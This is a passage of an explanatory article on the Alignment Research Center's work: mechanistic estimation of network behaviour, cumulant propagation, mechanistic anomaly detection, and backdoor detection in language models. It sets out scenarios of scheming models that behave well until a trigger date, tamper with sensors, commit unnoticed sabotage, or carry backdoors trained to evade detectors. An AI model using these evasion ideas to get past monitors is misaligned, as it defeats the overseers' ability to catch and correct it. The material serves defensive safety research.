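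Yip and colleagues found an exception of the opposite kind, where the networks do better than the short explanation predicts. When two points lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the networks should struggle with such pairs. They do not, because most units also respond weakly to a second pattern, which strengthens the correct answer in exactly these cases. Earlier accounts had overlooked this second pattern.

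Adding exceptions to an explanation makes it longer, but not necessarily too long. Naming one of 256 inputs takes 8 bits. If a circuit followed a 23-bit rule except on three inputs, the rule and the list of exceptions together would take about 47 bits, still far fewer than the 256 bits needed to list every output.

An exception that nobody has seen is a harder problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer "hard-to-vary" explanations, those for which no small change would improve the balance between simplicity and fit to the data. This is a sensible defence against explanations that people patch after every failure. But if a network misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase that does not occur in the data, mentioning the phrase complicates the explanation without improving the fit, so the explanation that omits it is better by this standard.

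A prover who covers the whole domain cannot overlook the phrase in this way, because they have to bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Any valid bound must be large enough to allow for the misbehaviour, so the attempt to prove that the network never misbehaves will fail. But it will usually fail for a harmless network too, because structureless errors also make the bound large. The prover cannot tell from the failed proof whether the unexplained part contains a secret trigger or only noise that cancels out.

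Compact proofs have so far worked only for one-layer networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe extending them to much larger models as an open problem.

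## Estimating behaviour from a model's structure without proof

ARC uses heuristic explanations instead of proofs about large networks. These are estimates derived from known structure, made by assuming there is no further structure until someone points it out.

### Presuming that there is no pattern

In the earlier example of a sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1, someone who knows nothing about the signs can sensibly estimate the total as 0, give or take about 10. Proving that the total falls in that range would mean ruling out every pattern that could make too many signs agree, and the only general way to do that is to add up the terms. Someone making a heuristic estimate presumes instead that the signs are unrelated. If they then notice that the last 50 signs repeat the first 50, the estimate stays at 0 but the margin grows to about 14. If the last 50 terms each have the opposite sign to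 the matching term in the first 50, the sum is exactly 0.

People already reason this way about fixed mathematical facts. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of the trillionth digit of π. The digit has only one value, but someone who hasn't looked it up can reasonably give it a 50% chance of being even.

Applying this kind of reasoning to a neural network produces a mechanistic estimate, which is a number describing the model's behaviour. The estimate is deduced from the model's weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

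### A hundred identical answers

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how estimating from structure differs from sampling, using the example of a model that reads *n* bits and returns a number. A simple analysis of the weights suggests that the average output is 0 and reveals nothing else. Someone then runs the model on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time.

- Sampling estimates an average of 1, because it treats the 100 inputs as representative of the rest.
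- A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2<sup>n</sup>. It counts a 1 for each input it has checked and keeps the original estimate of 0 for all the others.

For 30-bit inputs, the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000009, which is almost completely wrong if the model returns 1 on every input. ARC responds that such uniform behaviour should have a short explanation, and that the estimator can return 1 once it receives that explanation. Until then, the estimator infers nothing from the 100 results about other inputs. This strictness matters because a model that recognises tests and behaves well only in them would also pass all 100.

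In other cases the presumption is a better guide than the data. For example, very close to half of the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Among the numbers from 1 to 20, only eight do, which would suggest 40%. A mechanistic estimator that starts from 50% for every number adjusts only the 20 it has checked, so its estimate stays within a few billionths of one half.

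This estimate assumes that the result for one number carries no information about the others. When ARC described the example in June 2026, it said this assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The hypothesis implies that even and odd cases balance over long ranges about as well as coin tosses would. That is enough for this estimate, although it does not make the individual results independent in every sense.

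ARC's rule against extrapolation also applies to the parts of a model. If two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not extrapolate that pattern to other inputs. It may still examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it infers nothing about the rest.

### What structure can save

Suppose a program checks a model's answers and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If someone can show from the structure of the model and the checker that the three conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

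10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

Finding one such case by sampling would take roughly 10<sup>18</sup> inputs. ARC calculates that measuring each of the three conditions separately takes about a million samples, or three million in total. This is optimistic, because a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. But even a hundred times as many samples would total 300 million, still far fewer than 10<sup>18</sup>.

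The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single cause triggers all three, the real probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini's separately written programs failed together for the same kind of reason. In ARC's example, the assumption of independence rests on an understanding of the model's structure, so the estimate is only as reliable as that understanding.

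### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses random sampling as the standard for judging whether a mechanistic estimate is good enough. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of model, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, when the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the model.

In symbols, M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x) is the output of a model with weights θ for a context *c* and an input *x*. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which three things hold at every tolerance ε:

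1. G takes no more time than about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of the model, up to a constant factor.
2. E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])<sup>2</sup>] ≤ ε<sup>2</sup> E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)]]
3. G is mechanistic.

E stands for average and Var for variance. The left side of the inequality is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random runs. For ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 runs.

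A random context prevents the estimator from simply copying the model's average output from the explanation. The context determines which of a huge number of possible questions the estimator has to answer, and a short explanation cannot list all the answers.

ARC believes the principle because sampling can only detect a deviation that has a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap of that size over 2<sup>100</sup> inputs is far too large to be chance, so something in the circuit must produce it. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. Given an explanation that includes this fact, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits. A structural fact makes exhaustive checking possible here, just as the rounding step did for the aircraft networks.

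The same example shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If the estimator has time to evaluate only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, and the outputs follow no pattern, its estimate is only slightly better than one from 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

The principle is not yet a mathematical statement, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC tried to replace the term with a property that a computer could check. The squared error of sampling after *t* samples is proportional to 1/t, so the squared errors summed over all *t* grow without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, so that its squared errors would add up to a finite total. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property.

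The attempt failed in December 2026. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and that they checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean. They consider the main conjecture very likely false. The property would not have separated mechanistic estimators from others even if the conjecture were true, because some sampling methods that spread their inputs evenly also have it. Hilton and colleagues see this as a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which does not require an estimator to beat sampling. But the principle still depends on the judgement of a few researchers about what counts as mechanistic.

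### Carrying a distribution through a network

The best evidence for the principle comes from networks with random weights. ARC's method for these networks, cumulant propagation, follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of running individual inputs, and describes that distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much units vary and how far they vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how a distribution departs from normal.

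The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. In ARC's tests, each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of the others.
2. Where the network multiplies by weights and adds, calculate how the cumulants change.
3. Where the network applies a function such as ReLU, approximate the new cumulants and drop those above a chosen order.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the average output.

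A tiny network shows the effect of each order. Let *x* follow a standard normal distribution, and let

y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1)

| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated average of *y* |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances of the first two units | 0.238 |
| Also their covariance | 0.153 |
| Also third-order cumulants | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The two inner units are never active at the same time, because one needs a positive *x* and the other a negative one. The estimate in the first row ignores this and treats them as independent. Accounting for it removes most of the error, and the third-order correction removes most of what remains. None of these estimates requires running the network. Random sampling would typically need about 90,000 inputs to be as accurate as the third-order estimate.

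*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. For a network with *n* units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε<sup>2</sup>, on average over random weights, if the depth is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU gave similar results.

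In tests with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that in some cases with four layers they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling did to reach the same error. With eight layers, adding fourth-order cumulants made the method worse than sampling. The comparison counts operations, and the method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

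The same approach works for some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Each condition involves three variables and rules out one assignment in eight. If 40 conditions on 20 variables were independent, about 5,000 of the roughly one million assignments would satisfy them all. But conditions that share variables are not independent, so the method multiplies in one condition at a time, tracks the interactions that matter most for the final count, and drops the rest.

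### Rare outputs

ARC is most interested in behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem by estimating how often small trained transformers would choose a particular unlikely token. One method searched for inputs that produce the token and corrected the estimate for the search, as in importance sampling. Another fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare case. Both beat plain sampling, but the search did better than the extrapolation.

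The later work on random networks gives stronger results for a method that uses no samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output is 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. They ran cumulant propagation with about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. If that many runs produced no 1s, the rule of three would show only that the probability is below about one in 1,900. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical relative error under 30%. It remained more accurate than the other methods tested down to probabilities nearly a hundred times smaller.

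Developers could also train a model against such estimates. Ordinary training corrects a dangerous mistake only if it occurs in the training samples, while an estimate based on the weights could include a mistake that has never occurred. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

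### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to everyone, with prizes for the most accurate estimates within a fixed number of operations. Participants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

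In the first competitive phase, however, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Errors in the cumulants carry over from layer to layer. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary of the published entries, cites a measurement in which the gain from third-order cumulant propagation fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The top-ranked teams had published nothing, so their methods may differ from those in the summary.

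Some participants combined the two approaches. One team used a quick calculation from the weights to sort units into those that are almost always off, those almost always on, and those that could be either. It then used its samples on the uncertain units. The calculation was too inaccurate to replace sampling, but it was useful for deciding what to sample.

For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. *Everything we tried*, by the participant 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that was about tenth in the provisional ranking. Good results in this phase would support ARC's approach for wide networks but would be weaker evidence about deep ones. The contest can also only identify the best algorithm so far, while ARC's prediction concerns the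 best possible one, so a win for sampling would be evidence against the prediction but would not refute it.

### From random weights to trained ones

These results are for networks with random weights, so they may have little bearing on the trained networks people use. Cumulant propagation works because low-order cumulants carry most of the information in wide random networks. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and a method that drops them would miss what the network has learned.

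ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the results for random networks are the base case. The induction step would be a way to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights. The explanation might specify which higher-order cumulants to track, or describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights. ARC does not have this step yet. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

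The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that this work is at an early stage. It is a collection of trained networks, each with 8 to 1,408 weights, that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
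| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC worked out how the output depends on the inputs in each of a few regions. From this, ARC predicted an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation needs only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions can grow exponentially as the sequence gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

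In the 432-parameter network, ARC found units that track the largest number so far and units that compute the largest number with one position left out. Comparing these values is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, and ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But the hand-built network has 22 hidden units to the trained network's 16, and most of the trained network's units have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. ARC has not been able to turn its partial understanding into a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It would consider doing so a major breakthrough, even though the network has at most a millionth as many parameters as current language models.

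### Whether every surprise has a reason

A mechanistic estimator could also fail because some behaviour has no explanation. Under the no-coincidence principle, ARC assumes that behaviour has an explanation if a reasonable estimate makes it extremely unlikely. For example, if a network's average output is far from the estimate that works for random networks, ARC expects to find something in the weights that explains the difference.

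A conjecture that ARC published in 2025 makes this precise for reversible circuits, which turn every string of bits into a different string of the same length. A 30-bit circuit has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 1,000 of these inputs should lead to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that none would is about one in 10<sup>445</sup>, so a circuit where none do should have a structural reason for it.

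The no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a fast program for checking explanations of why circuits of this kind, whatever their size, have the property. The program must accept a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property and reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. Without the second requirement, a program that accepts everything would qualify. The program may make mistakes on the remaining 1%, so an accepted explanation is strong evidence that the circuit has the property but not a proof.

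### Finding the explanation

Even if every behaviour has a suitable explanation, as the matching sampling principle holds, finding it could take far too long. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program tracks the model's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training, it would double the total computing time.

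Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, considers it very likely that all such behaviour has a good explanation. In August 2026 he gave a less than 50% chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the networks. He argues for optimism on the grounds that mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so automatic training might also be able to find explanations for the networks it produces. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

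Someone could also hide a model's structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A developer could scramble a network's weights in the same way, and analysing the finished weights would then not help. ARC again proposes recording structure as it forms during training. This could protect a developer who trains a model, but not a customer who receives only the weights.

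The estimator may also have to rely on claims in the explanation that it cannot check. Suppose a developer tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The chosen weights may contain no pattern that reveals this, so the explanation can only include a bare assertion that the network is unusual. ARC accepts such assertions because the program that writes the explanation had access to the selection process. An outside assessor would also need evidence that the record of training is genuine and complete.

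### What a revisable estimate can support

Unlike a valid proof, a mechanistic estimate can be wrong, because each presumption of independence may overlook a connection. A later explanation can raise an estimate from 10<sup>−18</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup>. ARC claims only that when a presumption fails, someone could give an argument that corrects it. A developer could still release a model based on a wrong estimate before anyone has found that argument.

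The theorem about wide random networks gives a statistical guarantee. If the average squared error over random weights is ε<sup>2</sup>, then at most 1% of the networks have an error larger than 10ε. This guarantee covers a network picked at random, but training does not pick networks at random. A guarantee for a trained model would require a similar theorem about the training process, and no such theorem exists yet.

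Every estimate also refers to a particular distribution of inputs. Analysing a model's weights cannot show how often users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC is willing to learn this from samples, because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world's data this way. Attackers, however, choose their inputs to cause failures, so a claim about attacks would need a separate estimate.

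## Mechanistic anomaly detection as a check on untested inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses an explanation of a model's behaviour to check new inputs one at a time, a more modest goal than proving or estimating what the model does across all inputs. If a model has behaved well on a set of trusted examples and someone knows why, a program could check whether the model's output on each new input arises for the same internal reason, and flag the input if it doesn't.

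### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not show in its ordinary outputs. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond.

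In the trusted examples, the model predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it would predict the same pictures if a robber were going to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. An owner who looks only at the predicted pictures cannot tell a good plan from one that ends in theft.

The model should compute the two predictions differently. Normally the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next because light reflects off the same arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake, every pixel is the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation does not apply.

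The argument that this could make a model safe has five premises:

1. The model's good behaviour on trusted data has an explanation in terms of its weights and the inputs it receives.
2. Someone can find that explanation.
3. A program can tell whether the explanation also accounts for the output on a new input.
4. Harmful exceptions would need a different explanation.
5. Harmless new situations mostly would not.

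If all five are true, developers can catch harmful behaviour that they have never seen and could not define. This would include a model behaving well only when it recognises a test.

Enumeration checks every possible input in advance. Jia and Rinard, for example, could run their aircraft network on all 860,672 possible states before any flight. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks each input as it arrives and lets the output take effect only if the usual explanation applies. If this check works every time, the universal claim "the model never does harm" follows from what is known about the trusted data.

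The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged input, but acknowledges that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some situations.

### What counts as the same reason

A diamond can appear on camera for several reasons, and we might not know which of them are bad. ARC proposes setting a limit on the share of trusted examples that could have a bad cause. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a 1% limit.

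| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted examples | Result if this is the only cause on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight reflects off it | 70% | Accepted |
| Lamplight reflects off it | 29% | Accepted |
| Emergency lighting reflects off it | 0.9% | Flagged |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.1% | Flagged |

The program checks each new input against every set of causes that accounts for at least 99% of the trusted examples, since any of these sets could be the complete set of good causes. It flags the input if any of them fails to account for it. Every such set includes daylight and lamplight. A set can reach 99% without tampering, so the program flags tampering without any information that it is bad. It also flags emergency lighting, which is a false alarm.

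With a limit of 0.5%, the program would accept emergency lighting and still flag tampering. But the owner can lower the limit only if they have good reason to believe that bad causes are even rarer. ARC notes that real explanations will not separate into a neat list of causes like this one.

### Finding the explanation

ARC thinks the explanation exists because of the no-coincidence principle, which is a conjecture. Finding the explanation may be harder. In 2022 Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could do it, and ARC still cannot fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters.

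The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since developed heuristic explanations, partly for this purpose. But an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View* (2026) that nobody had turned the hope of using them this way into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The researcher could not say how the method would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

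### Two reasons that look alike

Even when we have an explanation, it might take too long to check whether it applies to a new input. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano illustrates this with the Fermat test, which tests whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and checking whether *n* divides a<sup>n</sup> − a. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a few tries.

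The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, because it has no smaller factors that could cause a failure. The Fermat test gives the same result in both cases.

Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search would almost never find one. But if someone asks an AI system for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the system may well return a Carmichael number. In the same way, an AI system that searches for plans with good-looking results could find one that tampers with the camera.

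Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so the example does not refute the premise. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can separate them, but gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the premise is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the premise is false, other methods of inspecting models have the same problem, because they too would sometimes need a test that does not exist.

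### A model that waits for day 50

In a 2023 interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Daniel Filan objected that a scheming model might always act for the same reason. Suppose that every day a model makes the plan "behave well until day 50, then take over", checks the date and acts accordingly. On day 50 it follows the same plan as on day 3, so there may be no anomaly to detect.

Xu replied that the plan explains the model's good behavior on the trusted data only when combined with the fact that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the explanation fails and the program raises an alarm, without having to predict what the model will do.

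This reply is convincing as long as the model never misbehaved on the trusted data. If it had already committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, the explanation would have to cover its behavior both when it expects to be caught and when it expects not to be. A much larger act of sabotage could then fit the same explanation. ARC's limit on bad causes allows for a few such cases but not frequent ones, and sabotage too subtle to notice is hard to count.

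Xu's rule can also raise false alarms. If it flags every change in something that was constant in the trusted data, and that data only includes dates up to 2023, it will raise an alarm on 1 January 2024.

### Alarms about harmless surprises

False alarms should be manageable if new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. If a condition held in all of a million trusted examples, the chance that the next input is the first exception is at most about one in a million, because the exception was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence. Xu therefore expects a false-alarm rate of roughly one divided by the number of trusted examples. This is right for a single condition, but a model whose behaviour depends on 10,000 such conditions could set off false alarms on up to 1% of inputs. More trusted data would lower that rate.

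The harder case is a situation unlike any in the trusted data. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI system stops them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason. If the program flags this plan, it blocks the kind of inventive defence that the owner wanted from a capable AI system. If it accepts the plan because "the AI protected the diamond, as usual", that description of the usual reason may be so loose that it also covers a scheming model doing "what serves its goals, as usual".

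ARC responds by asking only whether the sensors are correctly reporting that the diamond is in the vault, since the owner does not care why it is still there. Xu writes that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but can be in the vault "for any reason".

A second sensor lets us separate the two. Suppose a scale under the diamond also reports whether the diamond is there, and each sensor reports a diamond in half of the trusted data. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond 25% of the time. But both do so 50% of the time, because the same diamond triggers both. Any good explanation of the trusted data has to include this common cause. It can leave out the possibility that both sensors go wrong together, because that almost never happened in the trusted data.

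A new defence changes why the diamond is safe but not why the sensors agree, so the program accepts it. If someone tampers with both sensors, the explanation may account for each false reading separately but not for their agreement, in which case the program flags the tampering.

Tampering is also fragile, so a more direct test might be to remove parts of a proposed plan and see whether the model ever predicts that the sensors will give conflicting readings. If the AI system carried out only half of a tampering plan, the camera might show a diamond while the scale registered none. Half of an honest defence might let the robber succeed, but both sensors would then show the loss.

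This test can miss tampering and can also flag honest behaviour. An AI system could hire an accomplice who tampers with both sensors. Removing the step "hire the accomplice" would then remove all of the tampering, so the sensors would never disagree. An honest system could fail the test if a robber attacks both sensors and the system defends both, because removing half of the defence leaves one sensor working and the other compromised. The number of ways to remove parts of a plan also grows quickly with its length, and exceeds a million for a plan with 20 steps. Removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might solve some of these problems, but ARC does not yet have the formal account of explanations this would require.

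### Alice, Bob and the outliers

Experimenters cannot yet compare explanations, so they compare activations and look for statistical outliers. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer. A detector therefore has to recognise the method and cannot rely on wrong answers as a sign of it.

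Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter of the questions, with 12 new names from each group. The easy questions stand for cases people can check, and the hard ones for cases they cannot.

A typical detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations lies from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary. If one unit normally varies by about 1 and another by about 10, a departure of 5 is suspicious in the first unit and ordinary in the second.

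The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best detector's average over all tasks.

| What the detector could learn from | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
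| Trusted examples and unlabelled test examples | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Trusted examples only | 0.852 | 0.762 |

The scores in the second row are more relevant to preventing a catastrophe, because there the detector has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs.

Even an AUROC of 0.936 would be too low for rare failures. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. The detector would then catch about 43% of the anomalies. If 100 out of a million inputs were anomalous, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and miss about 57 of the 100 anomalies.

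No detector worked on every task. On arithmetic, the best ones were almost perfect for both models. On questions about city populations, the average score was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, although Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently there. The population questions had a flaw, because the correct answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never "true" for the hard ones. But Llama's average was also close to chance, at 0.528, on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

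Mistral's best detector scored 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so the answer itself could not reveal the faulty rule. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work in such cases. However, the detector may have responded to the names. In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". When Johnston and colleagues added more names, a Mahalanobis detector did the same or worse on every task but one.

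Outlier detection is therefore only a proxy for Christiano's idea, which is to check whether the usual explanation still accounts for the model's output. Outlier detection measures whether the model's activations look unusual. A model that adds larger numbers than it ever has before may have unusual activations and still use its normal method. An attacker can also train a model to misbehave while its activations look normal.

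### Asking whether trusted examples account for an output

A method from 2026 comes closer to comparing reasons. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how two outputs respond to small changes in the weights:

1. Change all the weights slightly, in a partly random way, and repeat this many times (1,000 in the main language-model tests).
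2. After each change, measure how strongly the model still favours its original output on the new input, and do the same for each trusted example.
3. Calculate how closely the measurements for the new input rise and fall with those for the trusted examples.
4. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

If the same parts of the model produce both the normal output and the new output, a change that weakens one should usually weaken the other. The two should vary independently if the new output depends on a hidden mechanism that normal behaviour never uses.

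Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden modifications that change a model's behaviour when an input contains a trigger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The best of four older detectors scored 0.761, and the new method scored 0.982. On another model, trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, the older detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910 and the new method scored 1.000. But that model had not learned to evade the new method, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would catch an attacker who knows how it works.

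The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, where Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum and so believes 12 + 14 = 36. But the trusted questions were as hard as the others, so this test lacked the main difficulty of Johnston and colleagues' experiment.

A variant of the method scored 0.939 at telling familiar kinds of images from very different ones. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, which it is for a tool meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the result is a warning for Christiano's argument, because an unfamiliar image is not harmful in itself, so flagging it is a false alarm.

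The method takes about 12 seconds per example on a model with two billion weights, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the older detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags. This saves time but cannot catch anything the faster detector misses.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The theoretical paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that someone who trains a certain kind of model can plant a backdoor that no detector can feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can then alter an input to change the model's answer.

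This result concerns examining a model before use. Mechanistic anomaly detection has an easier task, because the detector also sees the input that triggers the backdoor. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence of this kind. The defence averages the model's answers over random variations of the input and works if the model's output changes smoothly enough.

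Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and a function that answers yes or no.
2. A random input from that source becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.
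4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights.

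Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender trains a new function on about 200,000 random inputs, labelled with the suspect function's answers. The chance that these include an affected input is under 20%, so the new function usually learns the original behaviour. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input being checked. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender reports a backdoor. The bound in Christiano and colleagues' proof implies that this succeeds at least 98% of the time.

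ARC doubts this defence would work against a scheming model. Such a model would not time its betrayal at random, and a new model trained the same way might also scheme.

Defenders with limited time do worse. Boolean circuits can express essentially anything that a neural network can, and Christiano and colleagues prove that for circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that, if two circuits behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

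Nobody has proved either assumption. One-way functions cannot exist if P equals NP, and whether it does is an open question. The known way to build such a scrambler also relies on particular mathematical problems being hard, so a fast algorithm for one of those problems would remove the main reason to think such a scrambler exists.

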